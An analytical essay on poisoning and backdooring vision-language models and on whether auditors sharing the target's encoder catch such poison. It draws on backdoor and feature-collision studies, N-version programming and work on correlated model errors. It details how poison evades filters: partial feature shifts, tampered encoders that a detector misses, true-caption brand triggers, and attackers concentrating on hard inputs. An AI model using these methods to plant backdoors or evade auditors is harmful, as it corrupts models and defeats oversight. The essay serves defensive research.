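The derivation suggests that an attacker who knows about the filter should find it hard to get a feature collision past an auditor with the target's own encoder. The auditor detects the poison from the same features that the target model learns from, so an attacker who restores Biden's features to the Biden photo also removes the poison's effect. Duan and colleagues saw the connection between features and effect when they varied the permitted pixel change from 2/255 to 32/255. The attack was strongest at 8/255, about where the distance between the features stopped falling.

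Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against an attacker who had full knowledge of the filter and could alter the images, reword the texts, or do both to make the poisoned pairs fit in with their neighbours. For the BadCLIP++ attack, one combination reduced TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without a filter from 87.40% to 8.07%. Altering the images in the MP-Nav attack reduced its success rate without a filter from 94.33% to 3.89%, and TraceGuard still caught 75% of the poison. Rewording alone left both attacks about as strong as before, and TraceGuard still caught all of their poison.

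Text-Guided Backdoor shows that hiding an attack does not always weaken it. It attacks systems that search for pictures using an image and a text together, and its trigger is an ordinary word combined with slight changes to the images. One rewording cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 12.67%. Without a filter, the attack's average success rate rose from 26.46% to 33.88%, although results varied widely between training runs. After filtering, the reworded attack still succeeded 16.49% of the time, compared with 1.55% for the original.

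Shadowcast still succeeded 55% of the time at 0.55 of full strength, where the features of the poisoned photos presumably lay somewhere between Biden's and Trump's. A shared-encoder auditor might well accept "Joe Biden" as the name for some of those photos, so an attacker who can add more pairs may prefer many weak collisions to a few strong ones. The published tests don't show at what strength a clean model's answer changes from "Biden" to "Trump".

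## How the auditor and the target model come to be wrong together

An auditor that uses the target's frozen encoder receives all the visual information the target will learn from, but it can still pass a harmful image-caption pair. The encoder may lose the one detail that makes a caption false. Somebody may have tampered with the encoder before both developers downloaded it. Altering an image may shift its features enough to teach the target something false but not enough to make the auditor reject the pair. Some poisoned pairs also have true captions, and an auditor that only compares captions with images will pass them whichever encoder it uses.

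### Pictures that CLIP can hardly tell apart

Suppose an attacker takes a photo of a dog facing left and captions it "a dog facing right". If the encoder gives left-facing and right-facing dogs nearly the same features, the auditor has no basis for rejecting the caption, so it passes the pair and the target trains on it.

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, found many real photos with this problem. They searched two large image collections for pairs whose embeddings were almost identical in CLIP's ViT-L/14 (cosine similarity above 0.95) but quite different in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text (below 0.6). They called these CLIP-blind pairs and used 150 of them to build a test, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns). Its 300 questions ask about the detail that differs, such as which way a dog faces. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly,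 so random guessing earns 25%.

Human volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% right, which is no better than guessing. The details fell into nine patterns, including orientation, number, viewpoint and the state of an object. Larger CLIP-type encoders trained on more data improved on only two of the nine, colour and state.

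LLaVA-1.5 tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation of 0.87 across the nine. Tong and colleagues concluded that models inherit CLIP's weaknesses. That is plausible, but nine data points are few. Google's closed model Bard also had a correlation of 0.79, higher than the 0.71 of InstructBLIP, which has a CLIP-type encoder, so some patterns may be hard for every model.

Newer models do much better on MMVP. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 models, most of them from 2025, and *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) gives scores for GPT-5 and two Qwen models.

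| Model | MMVP pairs correct | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7% | Tong and colleagues |
| GPT-4V | 38.7% | Tong and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.8% | Basappa and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | Basappa and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 84.2% | Basappa and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.3% | *Reason Through the Latent!* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.7% | *Reason Through the Latent!* |
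| GPT-5 | 77.3% | *Reason Through the Latent!* |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because Basappa and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the nine patterns. The questions have also been public since January 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored below the guessing rate, which may reflect how the test extracted its answers more than the model's vision.

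The patterns that models handle poorly are still the ones an attacker would want. On average, the 11 models got 80% of the pairs right when the question was whether a feature was present, but only 57% for orientation, 56% for number and 52% for position. Gemma 3, which has a frozen SigLIP encoder, got a third of the orientation pairs right.

Counting remains hard for the models of late 2026. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three attempts, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. The benchmark excludes questions that models already found easy, so these results do not give error rates for ordinary pictures. They do mean that an attacker who looks for pictures on which a strong auditor miscounts will find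 some.

However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the encoder lost the detail. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied questions about the colour, material and shape of objects in more than 6,000 photos. They trained small classifiers to look for the right answer in the models' internal representations of each photo, and allowed for the classifiers' own mistakes. For at least 77.5% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 61.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, the model had enough visual evidence to answer correctly but failed to use it. These representations depended only on the image, so the evidence must have come through the encoder. The study did not cover orientation or counting, where the encoder may be to blame more often.

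### A visual error or a habit of wording

What the target learns from a false caption depends on whether the features contain the detail in question.

Suppose the shared encoder produces the same features for every photo of a dog, whichever way the dog faces. The clean data has 100 left-facing and 100 right-facing dogs, all with correct captions. Half the captions contain "left" and half contain "right", so the target model minimizes its training loss by giving each word a probability of 50%. An attacker then adds 100 left-facing dogs captioned "right". Now 200 of the 300 captions contain "right", and the probability of "right" that minimizes the loss rises to 67%. If the model always writes the more likely word, it will describe every dog as facing right.

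The model has learned a habit of wording that it applies to all the dogs, because it can't tell left-facing ones from right-facing ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is correct half the time, no better than guessing. But the attacker has chosen which mistake it makes, and that can matter. If the encoder gave open and closed gas valves the same features, training on photos of open valves captioned "closed" could produce a model that describes every valve as closed.

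If the features do contain the detail, the target can learn a real visual error, such as describing left-facing dogs as right-facing while still describing right-facing dogs correctly. An auditor made from the same model might not prevent this. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that vision-language models often fail to use fine visual details that they have no words for, although the details are present inside the model. Fine-tuning on a specific task taught the models to use them. An auditor without such fine-tuning could therefore ignore a detail that the target learns to misuse from the poisoned captions.

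A developer could tell the two outcomes apart by testing the trained model on dogs facing each way. A habit of answering "right" makes that answer more common for both, whereas a visual error makes it more common for the left-facing dogs. MMVP and HumanSightBench test finished models on true and false answers, so they can't show which outcome false captions usually produce.

The risk of a visual error is clearest when the auditor is a CLIP-score filter. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which has the same ViT-L/14 weights. Each test item had two pictures and two captions, such as a mug to the left of a plate and a mug to its right, and a model had to match both pairs correctly. CLIP matched both pairs in 1.9% of the items and LLaVA-1.5 in 93.2%. CLIP did worse than the 25% expected from guessing because it tended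 to prefer the same caption for both pictures, which is right for one picture and wrong for the other.

The main reason for the gap is that the CLIP score doesn't use the patch features. When Li, Koh and Du retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the whole-image vector, it scored 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way with the patch features. A caption that swaps left and right would therefore usually pass the filter, but the target model would have the information it needs to learn the relation backwards.

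### A tampered encoder that both models load

Anyone can download a public encoder, change its weights to add a hidden fault, and publish the result. If the auditor and the target both use that copy, they both have the fault.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested this kind of attack with a method called BadVision. (Self-supervised encoders, which include CLIP, learn without hand-made class labels.) They trained two public encoders further on 5,000 ordinary photos so that a picture with the trigger would get nearly the same features as one picture the attacker chose, such as a cat on a rug, while a picture without the trigger would keep its original features. They also trained the encoders not to react unusually to other small disturbances, because one way to detect a tampered encoder is to look for small disturbances that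 push many pictures towards the same features. The trigger is a single faint pattern that works on any picture and changes no colour value by more than 8/255.

Liu and Zhang tampered with two vision encoders. With the tampered ViT-L/14, LLaVA-1.5's captions contained the main subject of the attacker's picture for 100% of the triggered images from each of five collections. With the tampered ViT-g/14, the attack on MiniGPT-4 had a success rate of 98% to 99%. When Liu and Zhang left the encoders alone and only altered the images with one universal pattern, the rates were 10% to 53% for LLaVA-1.5 and at most 3% for MiniGPT-4, so most of the effect came from the tampering. InstructBLIP, which answers VDC's questions, uses an encoder of the same design as MiniGPT-4's.

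Ordinary use would not have revealed the fault, because LLaVA-1.5's benchmark scores on pictures without the trigger fell by an average of only 1.4 points. DECREE, a detector for tampered encoders, also missed it. DECREE flags any encoder that scores below 0.1, and these two scored 0.220 and 0.498, close to the scores of clean encoders.

Liu and Zhang did not test an auditor, but the consequences for one follow from the design. If a photo of a bus carries the trigger and is captioned "a cat lying on a rug", an auditor with the tampered encoder receives the features of the cat picture, so it passes the pair. Because the target shares that encoder, the pair teaches it nothing false, as with the photo of Trump that has Biden's features.

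The harm in this case comes from the encoder the developer installs, so screening training pairs can't remove it. As long as that encoder stayed frozen, the target would describe triggered buses as cats even if every training pair were clean. Having the auditor check the finished model's answers wouldn't help either, because the auditor would also describe the bus as a cat. An auditor with an untouched encoder would detect the error, but only if the check happened to include a picture with the trigger.

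A CLIP-score filter also depends on CLIP's text encoder, which can have faults too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, studied tampered text encoders in which a trigger word makes the whole caption produce the features of some other text, such as "cat". They also found internal text features with a similar effect in OpenAI's official CLIP, although nobody had planted them. A LLaVA-style target doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so such a fault would affect only the auditor. The filter could pass a false caption because of one word in it, and the target would then learn from the caption as written.

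### Alterations that move the features part of the way

An attacker may try to alter an image so that the auditor misjudges it and the target learns something false from it. If the altered image's features fully match a false caption, a target with a frozen vision encoder is almost unharmed, because it learns to pair the caption with features that already fit it. A partial alteration can be worse, because it may be enough for the auditor to pass the image while leaving some mismatch for the target to learn from.

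An attacker might caption a photo of a check-engine light "low fuel warning" and alter it so that its features lie between those of the two lights. The auditor's yes-or-no answer changes at some point between them, and the auditor passes the photo if its features lie just past that point. Training has no such threshold. The target learns to write "low fuel" for the in-between features, and the error may spread to ordinary check-engine photos, whose features are nearby. Weakened Shadowcast collisions may exploit this difference between auditing and training even with correct captions.

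Success rates for altered images vary widely, depending on the model and on whether the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, altered images using only the vision encoder of each of four models, then asked the full model to describe them. They first tried to make the model describe a second, randomly chosen picture instead. When each colour value could change by at most 0.05, or about 13/255, this worked for 41% of the images with Granite-Vision, 26% with FastVLM, 9% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2% with Phi-3.5-Vision. When any wrong description would do, it worked at least 93% of the time with every model.

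The lower figures matter more for screening. If a picture merely confuses the auditor, the auditor will probably find that it doesn't match its caption and reject it. To get a false caption accepted, the attacker has to steer the auditor to a specific answer. Random pictures are hard targets, though, and making one dashboard light look like another is presumably easier than making a dog look like a bedside lamp. Zini and colleagues tested models in use, not models in training or auditors, so their results show that errors in the features can reach the final answer, but not how often poison would pass an auditor.

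### Captions that are true and still do harm

Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to recommend one brand of tyre whenever a user's photo contains a bicycle. The attacker contributes photos of bicycles, each with a question and a reply that describes the photo correctly and then adds that this brand makes good tyres. The photos are unaltered, so the trigger is the bicycle itself, a natural concept, rather than an added pattern.

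If a picture is paired with a reply that describes a bicycle and recommends a brand, an auditor that checks whether the reply matches the picture will find a bicycle in both and pass the pair. The auditor is right that they match, because the description is accurate and the recommendation isn't a claim about the picture. The target model learns to recommend the brand when it receives the features of a bicycle.

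An encoder with a blind spot causes a different kind of failure. When an auditor passes a photo of a left-facing dog captioned "right", its answer is wrong, and an encoder that preserves orientation could correct it. The auditor's answer about the bicycle is right because the text fits both the photo and the features that the target receives, so a better encoder would only make the auditor more confident. Even a person with perfect eyesight would pass the pair if asked only whether the description was accurate.

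The remedy is to give the auditor a different task, such as flagging recommendations that the user did not ask for or counting how often a brand name appears with bicycles compared with other subjects. An auditor that shares the target's encoder could do either. Another option is to compare each pair with the rest of the collection, which is how TraceGuard caught the MP-Nav poison.

Liu and Zhang provide some evidence that an ordinary subject can work as a trigger. They made Shadowcast poison meant to make LLaVA-1.5 write a caption about a cat. The attack succeeded on 3.4% of test images when they built the poison around random photos, and on 86.0% when they built it around photos of golden retrievers and tested it on other photos of these dogs. This poison used altered images, so an auditor with the shared encoder might catch it. But users' photos of golden retrievers could trigger the poisoned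 behaviour without any added pattern.

### Whether a different language model would be enough

A developer might object that the auditor doesn't need a different encoder. It could keep the target's encoder, which helps against feature collisions, and use a different language model to avoid making the same mistakes as the target.

This should help with many mistakes. Li, Koh and Du tested three models that combine the same frozen ViT-L/14 with different language models. On a version of MMVP in which the models matched captions to pictures, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% of the pairs right, a model built on Phi-3 got 30.7%, and one built on Llama 3 got 50.0%. Veikherman and colleagues' results also suggest room for improvement, since most of the errors they studied came from the model not using evidence it had.

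A language model can partly make up for poor visual features. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala et al., 2025) tested three models with CLIP-based encoders. When the researchers made the features of each part of an image reflect less of the rest of the image, the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

But no language model can recover a detail that the features don't contain. A different one would also have to guess, though its guess might differ.

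Replacing the language model does not remove a backdoor from a tampered encoder either. Liu and Zhang moved an encoder they had tampered with from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 to the 13-billion-parameter version, which has a larger language model. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time, without further training of the backdoor. The two language models are closely related, so this did not test whether the attack works with an unrelated one. But the trigger makes the encoder give a picture of a bus nearly the same features as a picture of a cat, and any competent language model given those features should describe a cat.

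### Where a model resists an altered image

A study of what happens inside a model after an attack seems to support the objection more strongly. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered 200 photos from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B produce the caption "A coconut." They allowed changes of up to 16/255 and attacked the encoder alone before attacking the full model.

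They sorted the photos by result. For 38 photos, the attack on the encoder reached a set level of success and "coconut" appeared in the model's description. For 9, the attack reached that level but the description didn't mention a coconut. For the remaining 153, the attack fell short of that level, and they labelled these photos resistant.

They then used the logit lens, which turns the model's internal state at any layer into a ranking of the 152,064 entries in its vocabulary. If "coconut" ranks higher than it does for the unaltered photo, the internal state has moved towards the attacker's word.

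| Photos | Where the features enter the language model | At its last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 38 with "coconut" in the description | Up 5,724 places | Up 3,754 |
| 9 without it, despite a successful attack on the encoder | Up 2,274 | Up 3,232 |
| 50 of the 153 resistant photos | Up 3,619 | Down 1,580 |

In the resistant photos, "coconut" rose when the features entered the language model, then fell below where it started around layers 15 to 18 of 28. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder passes the attack through about equally in all the photos, and that the language model determines whether it succeeds. If so, two auditors with the same encoder but different language models could produce different results for the same altered photo.

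The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The resistant photos are by definition those on which the attack on the encoder did less well, so the encoder may explain part of their resistance. The 9 photos in the middle row are a better test, because the attack on the encoder succeeded there and the description stayed clean. In those photos, "coconut" was still well above its starting place at the last layer, with no sign of the reversal. The measurements are also correlations, and they come from one model and one target phrase.

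Another of the study's results looks like an error. After the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th as the next word for all 200 photos, altered or not. Arokiaraj and colleagues call this a constant of the architecture, but different photos should shift the ranking at least slightly, so perhaps the ranking was computed without the images.

Even if the language model can correct for altered image features, this would not make the auditor better at catching every kind of poison. Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a bed so that its encoder features resemble those of a coconut, and captions it "a coconut". An auditor that still labels the photo "a bed" correctly rejects the pair. But if the caption is "a bed", the pair is a clean-label feature collision. The auditor passes it, and the target trains on features that have moved towards a coconut. Because the language model has corrected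 for the alteration, the auditor misses the mismatch between features and caption that sharing the encoder was supposed to reveal.

Arokiaraj and colleagues suggest placing a detector between the encoder and the language model, before any such correction can happen. A simple classifier at that point distinguished the altered photos that produced "coconut" from the resistant ones with an AUC of 0.858, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They warn that this result is partly circular, because they had used closely related features to sort the photos into those groups. The study also did not test whether the classifier could tell altered photos from clean ones, as an auditor would need to do.

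## What makes a second check independent evidence

A developer who suspects that an auditor shares the target model's blind spots can run a second check and remove every pair that either one flags. The second check is worth running only if it catches poison that the auditor misses, so its value depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

Call the two checks A and B, and consider only the poisoned pairs. A and B are independent if knowing that A missed a pair leaves the probability that B missed it unchanged:

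P(B misses | A misses) = P(B misses)

If two checks miss poisoned pairs independently, the share of poison that gets past both is the product of their miss rates. Independence must be judged on poisoned pairs alone. Over a whole collection, two good checks agree almost all the time because both pass the clean pairs and flag the poison, and that agreement is harmless. Independence can also depend on the kind of poison. Two checks may be independent on mislabelled pairs and still fail together on feature collisions.

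### What independence does not mean

Two checks may not be independent even if they use different software and share no encoder. Software engineers found in the 1980s that programs with no code in common can fail on the same inputs.

Two checks that often disagree aren't necessarily independent. Suppose check A misses 5% of the poisoned pairs, and check B misses those and another 45%. They disagree about 45% of the poisoned pairs, yet B catches nothing that A misses. By contrast, two independent checks that each miss 1% of the poisoned pairs disagree about fewer than 2% of them.

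A check can also be independent but useless. If B flags pairs by tossing a coin, its misses are independent of A's. But it removes half of the clean data along with half of the poison that A missed, so the proportion of poison stays the same.

A check can be very different from the others and still catch nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model comply with a harmful request. One safeguard looked for unusual tokens without using a neural network, which made it the most unlike the others. It blocked none of the prompts in any of the three classes they tried.

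B's check adds evidence exactly when, among the pairs A has passed, B flags poisoned pairs more often than clean ones. Independence makes this easier to achieve, but B must also be sensitive to the poison.

### How much poison gets past both checks

If A misses a share m_A of the poison and B misses a share m_B, the share that both miss is

m_A·m_B + r·√(m_A(1 − m_A)·m_B(1 − m_B))

Here r is the correlation between their misses, with each miss counted as 1 and each catch as 0. The formula is a rearranged definition of correlation, so it holds for any two checks that judge the same pairs. When both have the same miss rate m, it simplifies to

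m² + r·m(1 − m)

Suppose an attacker plants 300 poisoned pairs among 29,700 clean ones, and each check misses 10% of the poisoned pairs. For simplicity, suppose neither check removes a clean pair. Before screening, 1 pair in 100 is poisoned. After A alone, 30 poisoned pairs remain, or 1 pair in 991. How many of those 30 B removes depends on r.

| Correlation r | Chance that B misses a pair A missed | Poisoned pairs left | Poison among the pairs both checks passed |
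|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3 | 1 in 9,901 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 16.5 on average | 1 in 1,801 |
| 1 | 100% | 30 | 1 in 991 |

With r = 1, the second check, B, removes none of the 30 poisoned pairs that A missed, and 30 were enough for Shadowcast to succeed more than 60% of the time. With r = 0, B leaves only three. With r = 0.5, B removes fewer than half of the 30, although it catches 90% of poison when tested alone.

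The last column also gives the probability that a single pair is poisoned. After A passes a pair, that probability is about 0.1%. A second "clean" verdict should cut it tenfold if the checks are independent, nearly halve it if r = 0.5, and leave it unchanged if r = 1.

Real checks also flag some clean pairs, and Bayes' rule takes this into account. To update the odds that a pair is poisoned, multiply them by

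P(B passes it | A passed it, poisoned) / P(B passes it | A passed it, clean)

For the coin, this ratio is 0.5/0.5, so the odds do not change. VDC, used alone on the Shadowcast data, passed 86% of the poisoned pairs and 77% of the clean ones. Its ratio is therefore 0.86/0.77, or 1.12, so a "clean" verdict should have made a developer slightly more suspicious of the pair.

Ideally, two checks would miss different poisoned pairs but wrongly flag the same clean ones. If each check wrongly flags 5% of the clean data, removing every pair flagged by either check discards 9.75% of the clean data when those errors are independent and only 5% when they coincide.

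### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random test cases to be included.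 Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as the 127 or so expected if failures were independent. Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

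Some of the students had independently made the same mistakes. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. This error made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers their objections. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got a similar result. They gave the original specification to AI coding agents that ran on models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the entry test produced 429 joint failures in a million cases, compared with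 about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

The extra programs helped even though their failures were correlated. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that in the 1986 data, groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were considerably less reliable than the best single programs. Multiplying the programs' failure rates together to estimate a group's reliability would still have been a mistake, because the failures were not independent.

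### Hard inputs are enough to make checks fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs with no shared code can fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. This can happen even without copying or common training.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams work separately, so for any particular x the chance that both programs fail is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs, this gives

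E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The joint failure rate is (E[θ])², the rate that independence predicts, plus the variance of θ. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so programs that fail independently on each particular input still fail together more often overall than independence predicts. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

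Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The gap is small because the two conditions are similar. In another of their examples, most inputs never cause a failure and a few cause many, for an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, five programs that vote would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but with this uneven difficulty it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

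The same reasoning applies to poison if θ is the chance that a check misses a given pair. Suppose 270 of the 300 poisoned pairs are easy and each check misses 2% of them, while the other 30 are hard and each check misses 82% of them. The overall miss rate is 10%, as before. Even if the two checks miss pairs independently within each group, about 20 poisoned pairs get past both, compared with 3 if misses were independent across all 300. The correlation r is 0.64, even if the checks share no code, encoder or training data.

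Li and colleagues' published tests of poison filters show the same effect with real attacks. On a mixture of equal amounts of five kinds of poison (Patch Backdoor, Targeted Poisoning, MM-Poison, Shadowcast and MP-Nav), the CLIP-score filter misses 41% of the poison and VDC misses 51%. If their misses were independent, 21% would get past both. The actual figure is about 37%, which makes r about 0.67, even though the two filters work in quite different ways. Most of this overlap occurs because Shadowcast and MP-Nav are hard for both filters to detect.

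### Checks that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team works in the same way and so finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For methods A and B, the joint failure rate becomes

E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

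A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two then fail together less often than independent programs would.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) later applied this mathematics to methods of finding faults, which are closer to auditors than whole programs are. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, they proved that applying the same method twice never does better than independence predicts, and does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. This includes running one auditor a second time with new random sampling. For two different methods, the result depends on the covariance. They also argue that forcing diversity is more likely to help in fault detection than in writing several versions of a program, because different detection methods can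 target different faults.

Feature collisions can, in theory, produce negative covariance. An auditor with the target's frozen encoder can reject the photo of Biden with Trump's features but passes the reverse case, and an auditor with an unaffected encoder does the opposite. If a collection held 150 pairs of each kind and both auditors behaved ideally, each would miss half of the pairs but together they would miss none, so r would be −1. This would mainly benefit developers of other models, because the reverse case hardly harms the frozen target.

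Changing the encoder cannot produce this effect for harmful pairs with true captions, such as the bicycle photos that promote a brand of tyre. Only a check with a different task can have a different θ for these pairs.

### What measurements on AI models have found

Measuring r for two auditors requires poisoned pairs that both have judged. The large studies of correlated errors tested language models on text-only question answering or jailbreak resistance, so they can suggest what causes errors to overlap but do not provide a value of r for poison screening.

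Raw agreement is a poor measure, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree about whether they got a question right or wrong 82% of the time. An older measure called error consistency removes this effect:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies if the models were independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends this comparison into a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). CAPA does not count two different wrong answers as agreement, and it uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one. A score of 0 means that two models agree as much as independent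 models with the same accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum.

For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA reduces to k. If the two checks also have equal miss rates, k equals the r in the joint-miss formula. A developer could therefore calculate CAPA for two auditors and use it as r, as long as the calculation covers only poisoned pairs. A calculation over a whole collection would mostly measure the auditors' agreement on clean data.

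Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of popular language models grew more similar as the models became more capable. They also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. An auditor shows a similar bias when it accepts a false caption because it would have made the same mistake.

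Shared ancestry explains part of the overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where guessing would give 13%.

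They then used a regression to relate this agreement to the models' shared features and accuracy. On Hugging Face, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more. Pairs in which both models were accurate agreed even more. Choosing an auditor from another company may therefore reduce the overlap somewhat, though the overlap may grow if that auditor is more accurate. Models with no known connection can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

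These percentages cannot replace r in the formula because they measure how often two wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong on the same question. Two auditors that both pass a poisoned pair have by definition given the same wrong answer. The results do suggest that the errors have common causes.

Sharing weights seems to make two models' failures overlap more than sharing a training recipe does. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that copies of one pretrained model fail on nearly the same jailbreaks, while models pretrained separately on the same data differ noticeably in which ones they fail on.

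Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of layered safeguards separates the effects of ancestry and difficulty most directly. They tested seven safeguards, including a guard model (a separate network that classifies prompts and replies as harmful or not), a filter for improbable text, and two classifiers that used the protected model's internal state. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, recorded which requests got through, and correlated these records for every pair. The mean correlation among the 15 pairs without the guard model was 0.585.

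That correlation alone is not strong evidence of a common weakness, because much of it arose from some requests being easy to get through whatever safeguard was in place. When the researchers attacked the model twice with no safeguard, the two runs correlated at 0.620. After they allowed for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the mean correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Difficulty therefore explained 71% of it, and a second statistical method gave 83%. This is the pattern Eckhardt and Lee described. On a model with stronger safety training, difficulty explained only about half as much of the association.

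One study, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026), covers vision-language models, though not their ability to detect poison. Zhang blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. Across six models, blurring tended to make little difference on the same pictures, with a mean rank correlation of 0.40. The correlation was 0.51 for models of the same family and 0.37 for models of different families, so changing the family, which usually also changed the encoder, removed only about a quarter of the overlap. The encoders probably did not cause most of the overlap. On 83 pictures that one model largely ignored, a simple classifier using each model's own encoder features could tell blurred from clean versions 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. A second auditor with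 a different encoder could therefore still miss the same detail if both language models fail to use the information their encoders provide.

### When the attacker chooses the inputs

These correlations are all averages over inputs that researchers collected. The main objection to relying on a measured r is that an attacker does not pick poisoned inputs at random from such a set.

A developer who tests both checks on the earlier set of 270 easy and 30 hard poisoned pairs finds that each check misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.64 between their misses. The developer therefore expects about 20 of 300 poisoned pairs to get past both. An attacker who discovers what the hard pairs have in common will make all 300 that way. Each check then misses 82%, and about 202 pairs get past both. Because the misses are independent within the hard group, the correlation falls to zero even though about ten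 times as many poisoned pairs get through.

The same warning applies to the measured rates for the five attacks tested against the CLIP score and VDC. Averaged over the mixture of attacks, 37% of the poison passes both filters, but an attacker who chooses Shadowcast gets 86% past both, and one who chooses MP-Nav gets all of it past them.

The overlap can also change with the inputs. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measured the failures of 14 models that process several kinds of input and reports that the average overlap between two models' failures rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to 0.49 under the strongest corruption. The measure divides the number of examples that both models fail by the number that at least one fails, so some of the rise comes from the models failing more often. Two independent models that each fail 30% of the time would score 0.18, and at 60% they would score 0.43. Corruption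 also differs from an attack, but overlap measured on ordinary pictures may still be a poor estimate of overlap on altered ones.

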